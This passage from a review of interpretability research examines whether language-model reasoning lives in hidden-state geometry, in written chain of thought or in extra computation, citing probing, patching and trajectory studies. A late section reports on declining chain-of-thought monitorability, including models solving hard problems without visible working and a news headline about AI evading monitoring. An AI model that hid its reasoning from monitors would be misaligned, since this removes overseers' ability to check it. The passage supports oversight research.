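For the word patterns from the previous section, Zhang and colleagues also used CKA to compare the hidden states from the two vocabularies. The similarity was highest in about the same middle layers, which fits their probe results. But some of the patterns in this test had three words and others had four, so part of the similarity could come from length. Their probes are better evidence because they used only four-word patterns, which avoids this problem.

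### Whether the estimates measure dimension

TwoNN becomes less accurate as the true dimension rises, and Ansuini and colleagues regard any estimate above about 20 as a lower bound. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the error cannot be the same at every layer, so it could distort the shape of the profile.

The argument is that nearly all network layers are Lipschitz functions, which means that they never stretch the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor. Such functions cannot raise the true dimension from one layer to the next, just as crumpling a sheet does not turn it into a solid block. Almost every published profile rises in the early layers, so those profiles cannot be tracking the true dimension. The conflict is greater for language models. A limited number of tokens can form only finitely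 many texts of a given length, so the representations of those texts are a finite set of points, which has dimension zero.

Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause of the rise in three language models using 10,000 prompts. In the early layers, distances between neighbours grew by similar amounts. If a point's neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.5 and a layer adds 3 to both, the ratio of the distances falls from 1.5 to 1.125, so the estimated dimension rises. Multiplying both distances by 4 would have left the ratio unchanged. Schulte and Rügamer also found that entropy rose and fell across the layers in almost the same way as the estimated dimension. They suggest that the profiles really show how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions.

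This is a serious objection to treating the estimates as the dimension of a smooth surface, but the theorem concerns distances that shrink to zero. Facco and colleagues had the more practical aim of counting the directions in which the data vary appreciably at a chosen scale, treating smaller variations as noise. A layer can increase that number without contradicting the theorem, for example by removing differences in brightness that had masked all other variation. A rise in the profile can therefore be real, although it depends on the scale and the measure of distance.

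Word frequency could also affect the profile. All the extracts in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues had the same length, so any two that ended in the same common word started with identical vectors at the last position. The distance between them was then zero, which made the ratio undefined. Problems like this make estimates near the input unreliable. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two estimators agreed closely at every layer except the first. But frequency alone does not explain the peak in the middle. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, keeping their frequencies but destroying the sentences, the dimension stayed low at every layer.

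The controls with random weights, shuffled labels and shuffled words are good evidence that trained networks process their inputs in distinct stages. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the early and middle layers analyse the text and that the later ones refine a prediction. Image classifiers separate their classes at a steady rate, but this is consistent with distinct stages because overlap between classes and the dimension of the cloud are different quantities.

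### Shape, content and use

A stage is much broader than a step of reasoning. The measurements average over thousands of inputs, so a layer that computed "spider" for one question would barely affect them. The profile would also look the same if the model had computed "ant" instead.

The shape of a layer's representations does not show how the network uses them. If we multiplied the second hidden unit's activation in the hand-built XOR network by 1,000 and reduced its output weight from −2 to −0.002, the network would give exactly the same outputs by the same steps, but its hidden states would be stretched along one direction. Distances, entropy and CKA can therefore all change without any change in what the network computes.

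Zhang and colleagues then subtracted one layer's contribution from the input to a later layer and ran the later layer again. Subtracting the contributions of middle layers changed the later layers' output the most. Later layers evidently depend on something that the middle layers contribute, but the experiment removed the whole contribution, so it doesn't test whether the low dimension itself matters. A more direct test, which Cheng and colleagues propose for future work, would limit the dimension of one layer at a time and measure which abilities get worse.

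## The view that shapes and paths carry the computation

People who think shapes carry the computation can accept that stretching a cloud of hidden states need not change what the network computes. Their claim is about shapes whose points correspond to the values of a known variable, such as a number or a probability. On this view, a model that adds two numbers arranges all the numbers along a curve and adds by moving along it, rather than keeping a separate rule for each pair. The curve and the movement then explain the addition, while a list of named steps leaves out how the model gets from one step to the next.

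The best argument for the view is its simplicity. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and a list of steps for adding them would need an entry for each pair, whereas one kind of movement could cover them all.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Suppose a machine has two internal settings, A and B, and prints a 0 or a 1 at each step. It prints 1 with probability 0.8 in setting A and 0.2 in setting B. After each symbol, it stays in the same setting with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. Someone who sees only the symbols can't be sure of the setting, but can give each setting a probability and update it after every symbol. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the update as

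η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)·1)

Here η is the row of probabilities, x is the new symbol, and the entry of T^(x) in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in setting i prints x and moves to setting j. The denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, so the new probabilities sum to 1. When the machine prints 1, the rows of the matrix are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the numerator is (0.37, 0.13), which sums to 0.5, so the new belief is (0.74, 0.26). A second 1 would move it to about (0.84, 0.16), and a 0 instead would move it to about (0.43, 0.57).

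With two settings, every belief is a point on a line between "certainly A" and "certainly B", and with three it is a point in a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer only on the symbols from a three-setting process whose possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. They then used linear regression to predict the correct belief from the 64 numbers in the final hidden state. This amounts to choosing a plane in latent space, and the hidden states projected onto that plane reproduced the fractal.

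Three results suggest that the fractal is not an artefact of fitting a regression with 64 inputs. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%, and the fractal emerged gradually during training.

Another process repeatedly printed two random bits and then their XOR. There are 36 possible beliefs about its state, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. A model that held only a running estimate of the next symbol would not need to keep these beliefs apart. The transformer did, although the regression could recover them only by using the states from all layers together. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the recovered beliefs, while distances between next-symbol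 predictions accounted for only 31%. This is good evidence that hidden states can hold more than a rough version of the next output.

These controls show that the beliefs can be decoded, but none of them changes a hidden state, so they don't show that later layers use the beliefs. They also don't show that the network applies the update formula. A transformer can attend to all the earlier symbols at once, so it could compute each belief from scratch instead of updating the previous one.

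### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested both whether a shape is present in a model's hidden states and whether the model uses it. They ran the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied Fourier analysis, which detects repeating patterns, to its early hidden states. They found patterns that repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers up to 99, the states' position along the direction in which they varied most also rose roughly in a straight line as the numbers increased.

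A curve that circles while moving steadily in another direction is a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the hidden state for a number a as

h_a = C·B(a)

where B(a) lists a itself and the pair cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. That makes nine numbers. They used regression to find the matrix C, which places the helix in latent space.

A model can add numbers on such a curve by rotating. Take 7 + 5. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. The angles add up to 432°, which is 72° after a full turn, the position of 2, the last digit of 12. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6°, so the angles are 25.2° and 18°, which add up to 43.2°, the position of 12. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, a few attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9–14, bring the two helices to the last token. Feed-forward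 layers 14–18 then combine them into the helix for the sum, and later layers turn this into an answer.

To test the shape, they used a variant of activation patching. They inserted the state that the fitted helix predicted for the first number, instead of restoring the real hidden state. The table shows how much this raised the logit of the correct answer at the best layer.

| What the researchers inserted | a + b | a × 1.5 |
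|---|---|---|
| The real hidden state | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| The helix | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| The first nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.65 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix reproduced most of the real state's effect and did better than the other approximations. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, and removing the helix from the hidden state damaged addition about as much as removing the whole state. Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B gave similar results. But the helix did worse than the principal components for multiplying by 1.5, whole-number division and solving x − a = 0, so the models probably also use other structure.

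The evidence for the helix is stronger than the evidence for the rotation. Inserting a fitted helix for the sum at the last token works well, which suggests that the model holds the result in that form but doesn't show how the feed-forward layers produced it. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which particular neurons implement rules of thumb instead of one definite algorithm.

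### Counting characters to the end of a line

Claude Sonnet 4.5 can keep to a fixed line width without any visible count in its J-space. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how an earlier Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does this. They found that the number of characters so far in the line corresponds to a position on a curve that occupies only a few dimensions of latent space. Families of sparse features divide the curve into overlapping stretches. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

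The model adds up the lengths of the tokens to get a position on the curve. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate the distance to the end of the line. If the line is 50 characters wide and the model has used 43, seven remain, so an eight-letter word won't fit. The model arranges its estimates along perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary can separate the cases where it should break the line from those where it shouldn't. The hidden layer of the XOR network also made its cases separable by a straight boundary, on a much smaller scale.

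Gurnee and colleagues supported this account with causal interventions. They also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the count. The resulting miscounts meet Harding's condition that a representation must be able to be wrong.

A single feature on such a curve may be hard to name. T-Tech's follow-up, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, found features that respond most strongly at particular positions in the line. Automatically generated labels often missed the role of these features in counting. This supports the idea that the whole family of features is a better unit of explanation than its individual members.

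Still, we can name the intermediate results in the sum and line-break examples, such as a total of 12 or seven characters remaining. The curve helps explain how the model stores these results and gets from one to the next. In these examples, that explanation complements the view that hidden states hold intermediate conclusions. The two views differ more on problems where nobody knows which variable to look for.

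### Paths through a written solution

Researchers study such problems by following the hidden state at a fixed layer as a model writes its solution token by token. Here, "trajectory" means this path across tokens, not across layers. If the path carries the computation, researchers might be able to tell good reasoning from bad by the path's shape, even without knowing what each point means.

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) had three versions of Llama 3.1 8B solve school maths problems in numbered steps, and saved the hidden state just before each step began. Linear probes could predict from this state which step was coming, with accuracy above 99% for the first step at every layer. Later steps became easier to tell apart in deeper layers. Probes trained on shuffled step numbers averaged only 59%. But a probe could succeed by detecting how much the model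 had written, and shuffling the labels doesn't rule that out.

Correct and incorrect solutions began with moves of almost the same size. Between the last step and the answer, correct solutions moved an average of 115 units, compared with 102 for incorrect ones. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) also reports larger changes in correct solutions, from token to token and from layer to layer. The difference was much smaller in a model without reasoning training, and weaker in subjects that mainly test knowledge.

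### Longer paths are less direct

Harder problems usually lead to longer solutions, and length alone changes the shape of a path. One common measure is directness,

D = distance from start to end / total distance travelled

Someone who takes N steps of equal length in random directions typically ends up about √N steps from the start, so D is about 1/√N. D is then about 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400, which makes the longer walk look less purposeful although both are equally random.

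In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) compared six reasoning models with similar models that lacked reasoning training, on 500 problems each in programming, mathematics and logical satisfiability. For each model, they predicted directness from the logarithm of the solution's length, then correlated the part that length did not predict with the problem's difficulty.

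In programming, the reasoning models' median correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73 before the correction and +0.41 after it. Paths on harder problems were thus more direct for their length, though they had seemed to wander more before the correction. The comparison models' corrected correlation was −0.04. The two groups were closer in mathematics (+0.05 for the reasoning models and −0.11 for the comparison models) and almost the same in satisfiability (+0.26 and +0.24). Reasoning training therefore seems to change the paths in programming, but there is little sign of a shape common to all reasoning.

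Correcting for length can thus reverse a result, so findings about path shape that lack this correction deserve little weight. Sun and colleagues checked whether length explained their result. They trained a classifier to predict from the late part of the path whether the answer would be right, and measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct solution above an incorrect one (0.5 is chance). The classifier reached about 0.85, compared with 0.65 for one given only the number of steps, and its score hardly changed when they balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect solutions.

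### Measures that ignore the movement

Some studies of trajectories use measures that don't depend on the path at all. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* proposes that reliable reasoning requires three things. The model's word vectors must vary in many dimensions, its hidden states must vary in few dimensions as it writes, and they must still spread widely within those few. A "reasoning health" score combines them:

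H = log(D_world) · V / exp(0.1 · D_stim)

D_world is the intrinsic dimension of the word vectors and D_stim that of the states during an answer. V measures the spread of those states as

V = ½ log det(I + (d/T)·ZZᵀ)

where d is the number of dimensions, T is the number of tokens, and the columns of Z are the hidden states minus their average. The score's rank correlation with results on reasoning benchmarks was above 0.9 across the models tested, although it uses no correct answers.

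However, neither V nor D_stim changes if the same states occur in a different order, so the score describes a set of states rather than a path through them. The study lists shuffling the tokens among the controls that failed to reproduce the compact shapes, but shuffling can't affect either measure. The models also ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models tend to have more dimensions, which tends to raise V, and they also tend to do better on benchmarks. The correlation could therefore largely reflect model size, and the study describes the score as correlational.

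Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, compared the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on law, science, code and mathematics. In law, the number of principal components needed to cover 95% of the variance fell from 501 in the small model to 274 in the large one, a drop Anderson calls "crystallization". In science, the number hardly changed. But Anderson calculated it from the states just before the models began to write, so it doesn't measure how the states moved afterwards. The number of problems also varied, from 164 in code to more than 7,000 in mathematics, and 164 points can't have more than 163 components. In mathematics the number was exactly 501 for both models, the same as for law in the small one, which suggests that the method capped the count.

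Anderson did measure movement in another test, where successive moves had an average cosine similarity of about −0.4 in every subject and at both sizes. He interprets this as a universal zigzag in transformer reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the states are independent points scattered around a centre. The expected similarity would then be about −0.5, because each point is the end of one move and the start of the next. A value of −0.4 is therefore close to what we would see if there were no path.

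He also trained a small network to predict the final hidden state from the initial one. Using a trained decoder to turn these predictions into answers gave 63.6% accuracy on legal classification questions, about ten percentage points above the baselines. If this works, it is evidence that the path matters less, because the endpoint can be partly predicted without it.

Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish faithful from unfaithful reasoning, using solutions with a deliberately inserted flaw as the unfaithful examples. By "faithful" they mean that the written reasoning is valid and fits the answer, not that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Their score combines how unusual the final hidden state is with whether the model's uncertainty about its answer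 falls smoothly or jumps around as it writes. Only the second signal depends on the order of events, and it measures confidence, not movement in latent space.

The combined score reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 on one set of maths solutions, depending on the model, but only 0.54 to 0.60 on a set of logic questions. CoE, an earlier score that does use the dynamics of the hidden states, reached only 0.52 to 0.60 on the same maths solutions. Gjølbye and colleagues describe a related finding by Damirchi and colleagues that, for paths across layers, full displacement vectors predicted whether reasoning was valid better than summary numbers did. The direction in which a state moves may matter more than the general shape of its path.

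### New questions and new wording

A classifier that recognises good reasoning should work on questions unlike those it was trained on. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on numbered solutions to school maths problems, and it worked only partly on other kinds of questions.

| Where the researchers tested the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New school maths problems, numbered steps | 0.87 |
| Harder maths problems | 0.73 |
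| Questions on many subjects | 0.64 |
| School maths problems, no required format | 0.60 |

The last row is the most worrying because the type of problem stayed the same and only the form of the solution changed. The probes for step numbers transferred much better. Paths in different subjects may therefore share an order of steps, while the signs of a coming mistake may depend on the task and wording.

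Even within one task, the path may predict only slightly better than its endpoint alone. Averaged over layers, the late part of the path gave an AUROC of 0.83, and the state just before the answer alone gave 0.81.

*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports a much earlier signal. Its classifier reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.88 after the first fifth of a solution in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. It reached 0.80 to 0.88 when given exactly 64 tokens of each solution, which removes differences in length. It was also tested on questions that were not in its training data. But there were only 86 questions with three solutions each, and on most of them a model was either always right or always wrong, so the classifier could do well by recognising hard questions, whatever path the model took. A better test would compare right and wrong solutions to the same question.

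Topic is another possible confound. Gjølbye and colleagues mention work by Zhou and colleagues that kept the logic of an argument fixed while changing the content used to express it, and found that the curvature of the path reflected the logic. Most comparisons between subject areas lack this kind of control, because law and mathematics problems differ in vocabulary and answer format as well as in the reasoning they require.

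### Changing the path

Sun and colleagues also tested whether changing the path changes the answer. They averaged the states of correct solutions at each step to get an ideal path, and nudged the model's state towards it whenever it strayed too far. Accuracy rose from 75% to 83% on problems with six steps and from 68% to 75% on those with seven, but hardly changed on shorter problems. At least 97% of the originally correct answers stayed correct.

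So the hidden state along the path affects the answer. But the ideal path is an average over many problems, so it can't supply the number that a given problem needs. The nudge may only keep the model working in an orderly way. In another experiment, pushing the state away from the region associated with finishing made solutions longer, and strong pushes made the model repeat itself. Both interventions seem to affect how the model continues a solution, which is much less specific than replacing 21 with 63 in a sum and getting the answer that follows from 63.

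Gjølbye and colleagues tried to change the shape of the path by shifting the hidden state along a direction that encodes difficulty. Larger shifts did not produce correspondingly larger changes in shape, so the cause of the association between difficulty and directness remains unknown.

One candidate is the text itself. Because the model reads back what it writes, a different solution will produce different hidden states whether or not the model reasons differently. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the text from that of the reasoning by controlling what the model read. They first trained probes to identify the correct answer from the final layer's state before and during a written solution. The probes generally became more accurate as the solution went on for hard logic puzzles and maths problems, but stayed about the same on a test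 of factual accuracy. The state before writing predicted poorly whether the written answer would be right, with an AUROC below 0.6, compared with 0.62 to 0.90 for the state after writing.

The researchers then gave one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solutions written by other models. Its probe accuracy became closer to that of the model that wrote the solution than to its own usual accuracy. Repeating the question did not improve probe accuracy, and neither did adding a row of dots or a solution to an unrelated problem, each as long as the model's own solution. The meaning of the text therefore mattered more than its length or the model's own weights.

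Coconut reasons without writing, by feeding its hidden states back into itself in place of words. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) measured the compactness, shape, smoothness and directness of the paths these states follow, and found no substantial difference between correct and incorrect reasoning. This is consistent with the possibility that text produces much of the difference between correct and incorrect paths in ordinary language models, although Coconut differs from those models in other ways.

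## The view that the steps lie in written text or in extra computation

If the text a model writes shapes how its hidden states change, the reasoning may lie in the text itself. On this view, when a model writes "the animal is a spider, and spiders have eight legs", the written statements are the reasoning steps, and the hidden states only help it choose each word. A rival view is that models do better on hard problems because they do more computation before answering, and that it hardly matters whether they use it to write sentences, make repeated attempts or produce rows of dots.

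### Three hypotheses and their predictions

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) compares both views with the hypothesis that the reasoning lies in hidden states. The three hypotheses predict different results.

| Hypothesis | What should affect the answer most | When the model should settle on its answer |
|---|---|---|
| H1: a path of hidden states carries the reasoning | Changing the hidden states | Often before writing it, or without writing it |
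| H2: the written chain of thought carries it | Changing the content of the text | As the text reaches it |
| H0: gains come from additional serial computation | Adding computation in any form | No particular time |

Wang favours H1 as a default, arguing mainly from other researchers' experiments. Wang argues that written reasoning often omits what drove an answer, and that hidden states sometimes contain information about the answer before the text does, or remain accurate when the text is wrong. Wang also points out that researchers have improved models' accuracy by adjusting a few internal features, without asking for a chain of thought. Wang accepts that few of these experiments kept the amount of computation equal, so most cannot rule out H0.

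H1 also has a built-in advantage over H2, because a model's earlier text can affect its later computation only through hidden states. We can distinguish the two hypotheses only by asking what carries an intermediate result from one step to the next.

### Why a model might need the text

The design of transformers is a good argument for the text view. No layer can pass its result back to an earlier one, so if a model works out "spider" at layer 60, only the layers above it can use that hidden state. The model has to write the result down to make it available to the first layer.

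A model with 80 layers can apply at most 80 layers in sequence before it produces a token. If it writes 100 tokens, each of which depends on the last, it can apply up to 8,000 layers in sequence. But the output of the last layer returns to the first layer only as a single token. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, that token carries at most log₂(130,000) ≈ 17 bits, far less than a hidden state with thousands of numbers. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers can handle, the model has to write some intermediate results into the text.

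In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested when models compute such results. They gave the models three worked examples and then problems like "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". The models wrote B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every layer and token position.

In Qwen2.5-7B, no probe on the problem statement identified A more than 18% of the time, but probes on the written working reached at least 97%. Probes identified B, which takes only one addition, about half the time before the working began. Across nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, the best accuracy for A before the working was 26%.

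Kudo and colleagues also used activation patching. They kept the written working fixed and replaced hidden states, one equation and four layers at a time, with states from a problem with different numbers. Replacing states in the written working could change the final answer to the other problem's answer, whereas replacing states in the problem statement had little effect. The states that affected the answer were mostly in the equation the model was completing or in the most recent equation that gave a value required for that step.

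This is good evidence that the models did not work out the answer in advance and then write a justification for it. It is weaker evidence that the text is the reasoning, because the researchers changed hidden states, not words. The probes also became accurate a few tokens before each value appeared in the text. Each addition seems to happen in the hidden states, and the text then makes the result available for the next one. This would also explain why removing the J-space did less harm when Sonnet 4.5 wrote out its working.

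Experiments that change the written reasoning have had mixed results. Kudo and colleagues cite two groups, Paul and colleagues and Bentham and colleagues, who replaced parts of the reasoning with counterfactual content. Both groups concluded that the answers did not follow the text closely enough to call it faithful. Answers depend on the text most clearly in systems designed to enforce that dependence. Wang describes systems in which a separate solver program computes the answer from the written steps, so changing a relevant step can change the answer. These systems show that reasoning can take place through text, but they do not show that it does when a model writes freely.

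### Dots in place of words

Writing out steps adds both content and computation, so an improvement over answering immediately doesn't show which helped. Supporters of the computation view can point to other methods that add computation, such as self-consistency, in which a model solves the same problem several times and gives its most common answer. With a well-chosen method of this kind, a small model can sometimes outperform a much larger one that uses the same total computation.

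In their 2024 filler-token experiments, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman tested the role of content more directly by replacing the intermediate text with meaningless tokens, such as dots. According to Wang, this preserved much of the gain from extra tokens on some tasks. The dots contained no intermediate results, so the models must have used the extra positions to compute something in their hidden states.

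The result fits the claim that extra computation helps, but not the claim that the computation has to be serial. When the tokens are always dots, the upper layers' results cannot return to the first layer. The model gets more positions where it can compute in parallel, but it still cannot carry out a sequence of dependent steps longer than its number of layers. Dots should therefore help with problems that split into many independent parts, and help much less with problems that need a long chain of dependent steps.

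Later work suggests that models don't automatically benefit from extra tokens. Some researchers have trained models specifically to compute over "pause tokens". In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a row of dots did not make the correct answer easier to decode.

A more basic problem is that the amount of computation cannot explain why a model gives one answer rather than another. When researchers replaced 21 with 63 in the hidden states during a sum, the model did the same amount of computation but gave the answer that follows from 63. Defenders of H0 can accept this result, because their claim is about why accuracy improves. But then their claim no longer conflicts with the view that hidden states hold intermediate conclusions. Wang also warns that if defenders redescribe every improvement as "more budget helped", H0 stops making predictions.

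### Answers that arrive before the text

If the text carries the reasoning, a model shouldn't know the answer long before the text reaches it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested this by cutting written solutions short and asking for the answer at once. Let a(r) be the model's accuracy when it sees a fraction r of its own reasoning, and g(r) the share of its correct answers that already appear in that part of the text. Their score is

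LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r)·(1 − g(r)) dr

If the model is right on 80% of problems halfway through, and the text already contains the answer in a quarter of those cases, that point contributes 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 to the integral. A high score means the model can often give the right answer before the text contains it.

For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the score in English was 0.53 on school maths problems but only 0.06 on competition problems. The models answered about a fifth of the school problems correctly in English with no written reasoning. This counts against the text view for easy problems and supports it for hard ones, at least for these models.

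However, the score overstates how much reasoning is hidden because it depends only on whether the text contains the final answer. If the visible part of a solution ends at "42 + 7" and the model answers 49, the answer counts as one the text has not reached, even though the text contains every step except the last.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) seems to provide stronger evidence against the need for a long chain. Mehrafarin and Konstas had Llama 3.1 8B solve a problem in writing, then copied hidden states from that solution, one at a time, into a run that asked for the answer immediately. Some copied states led to the correct answer and others did not. They used the averages of these two groups to compute a direction for each question, then rotated the last hidden state of the immediate-answer prompt to point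 along it. Average accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for ordinary written reasoning. The model wrote 19 tokens per question instead of 197.

But the researchers needed the full written solution to find the direction, and they used the correct answer to sort the states. For a yes-or-no question, choosing the states that produce the right answer comes close to supplying that answer. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, the rotation did not improve accuracy. The experiment shows that a hidden state can lead the model to the right answer in few words, but not that the model could have found that state without writing.

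### A readable answer may be the next word

Probes can also appear to detect an early decision when they are only detecting what the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles where a model discusses several candidates before choosing one. They looked at the hidden state just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. From these states, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate the model would mention and another to predict its final answer.

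The first probe was right 97% of the time, against 23% for guessing. The second was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. The final answer became readable only shortly before the model wrote it in the conclusion. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same gap between the two probes.

The probes in the arithmetic study may have been detecting the next number to be written, since they became accurate just before the model wrote each value, and a variable that the written working never mentioned stayed hard to decode throughout. The patching results don't depend on the probes, so they still show that the answer relied on the hidden states at the tokens of the working.

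Han and colleagues also report a clear exception. They let Qwen3-8B reason at length about multiple-choice exam questions and compared each probe with always guessing the most common letter. At positions where the next letter mentioned was not the final answer, the final-answer probe beat this baseline by 63 percentage points, and the next-letter probe beat it by 23. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe beat the baseline by 40 points. On questions the model got wrong, the final-answer probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 11%.

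So a model can contain information about its final answer before it writes the text, though the likely answer may still change. The researchers don't know why the two settings differ, because they changed the model, the task and the type of probe together.

### Hard problems without written working

Newer models can do much more without writing anything down. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been testing this as part of its work on whether people can monitor AI systems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, says that without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make such systems monitorable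 are weakening.

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimate how long a person would typically need for tasks that a model completes without a chain of thought at a 50% success rate. They find that this time has doubled roughly every year.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought to how well it predicts text before any further training. The usual measure of prediction is perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought, and so do models with certain changes to their architecture. According to draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*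 (2026), GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers more than once.

These results rule out the strong form of the text view, that a model must write its steps to solve a problem that takes people many steps. They don't decide between the other two hypotheses. A looped model is consistent with both, because it does more serial computation per token (H0) and does it in its hidden states (H1). Lower perplexity can come from better training, which adds no computation per token, or from a larger model, which does. Forty minutes of human work measures difficulty rather than the number of steps, since a model may recognise a shortcut that few students would see.

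### An experiment with computation held equal

Researchers need to change the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation independently to distinguish between the three hypotheses. Wang proposes six versions of each run, which might look like this for the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7.

| Version | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Lets the model write its working and answer 49 |
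| Changed text | Replaces the written 21 with 63 |
| Text control | Changes equally many words without changing any number |
| Changed hidden state | Leaves 21 in the text but puts 63 in the hidden state |
| Hidden-state control | Makes an equally large change in an irrelevant direction |
| Computation only | Adds tokens or attempts without changing any content |

If the text carries the result, changing the written 21 to 63 should make the model answer 133 (63 × 2 + 7), and changing only the hidden state should do little. If the hidden state carries it, changing that state to represent 63 should produce 133 even though the written number is still 21. To test H0, researchers would need harder problems that the model often gets wrong, and changes to the text or hidden states that improve its answers. If extra computation alone produces most of that improvement, H0 is the better explanation.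 Wang also wants researchers to measure when the model settles on an answer, and to decide in advance which results would count against each hypothesis.

Changing the text also changes the hidden states that the model computes from it. Researchers therefore also need to corrupt the text while preserving the relevant hidden states, then corrupt those states while preserving the text, and compare the results.

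Wang ran a version of this programme on three models, choosing the best method of each kind and comparing these methods using about the same amount of computation. Wang measured computation as a weighted total of operations such as writing tokens, intervening on hidden states and exploring alternative solutions.

| Task | Most accurate kind of method | Lead over the next best |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | Hidden states | 1.9 points |
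| Questions that required a written search plan | Text | 2.3 points |
| Harder maths | Extra computation | 3.4 points |
| Programming | No clear winner | 0.6 points |

On school maths, corrupting the text while preserving the hidden states did 4.9 points less damage than corrupting the hidden states while preserving the text. On the questions with a written plan, it did 1.9 points more damage. The second result is partly due to the set-up, which made success depend on the plan.

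The results on harder maths problems fit poorly with the paper's title, since those problems surely require reasoning. Wang classifies them as tasks dominated by search and presents H1 only as a default for ordinary cases. However, methods that use the same total computation can differ in how much of it is serial. Ten short attempts run in parallel can use as much computation as one long solution while allowing far fewer sequential steps, and Wang's computation-based methods include self-consistency, which works this way. A stricter test of H0 would also match the number of sequential steps.

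## Whether a model uses what an observer can decode

To replace 21 with 63 in a hidden state, researchers first have to find where the state holds 21, usually with a probe. Sceptics object that a probe shows only what an observer can extract, which may be a pattern that no later layer uses. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the hand doesn't use the child's age to hold a cup. If the objection is right, finding "spider" in a hidden state is no evidence that the model used "spider" as a reasoning step.

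### Probes that learn the task themselves

An early form of the objection concerned the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether probes read parts of speech from hidden states or simply learn them from the labels. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "ran" might always count as an adjective, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. A network has no reason to compute random tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The probe's selectivity is

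selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On states from ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, 26 points, is the probe's selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

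*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on the control task comes only from the probe. The random tag depends only on the word, which hidden states usually encode, so part of the control score may come from the states. The paper's own probe scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

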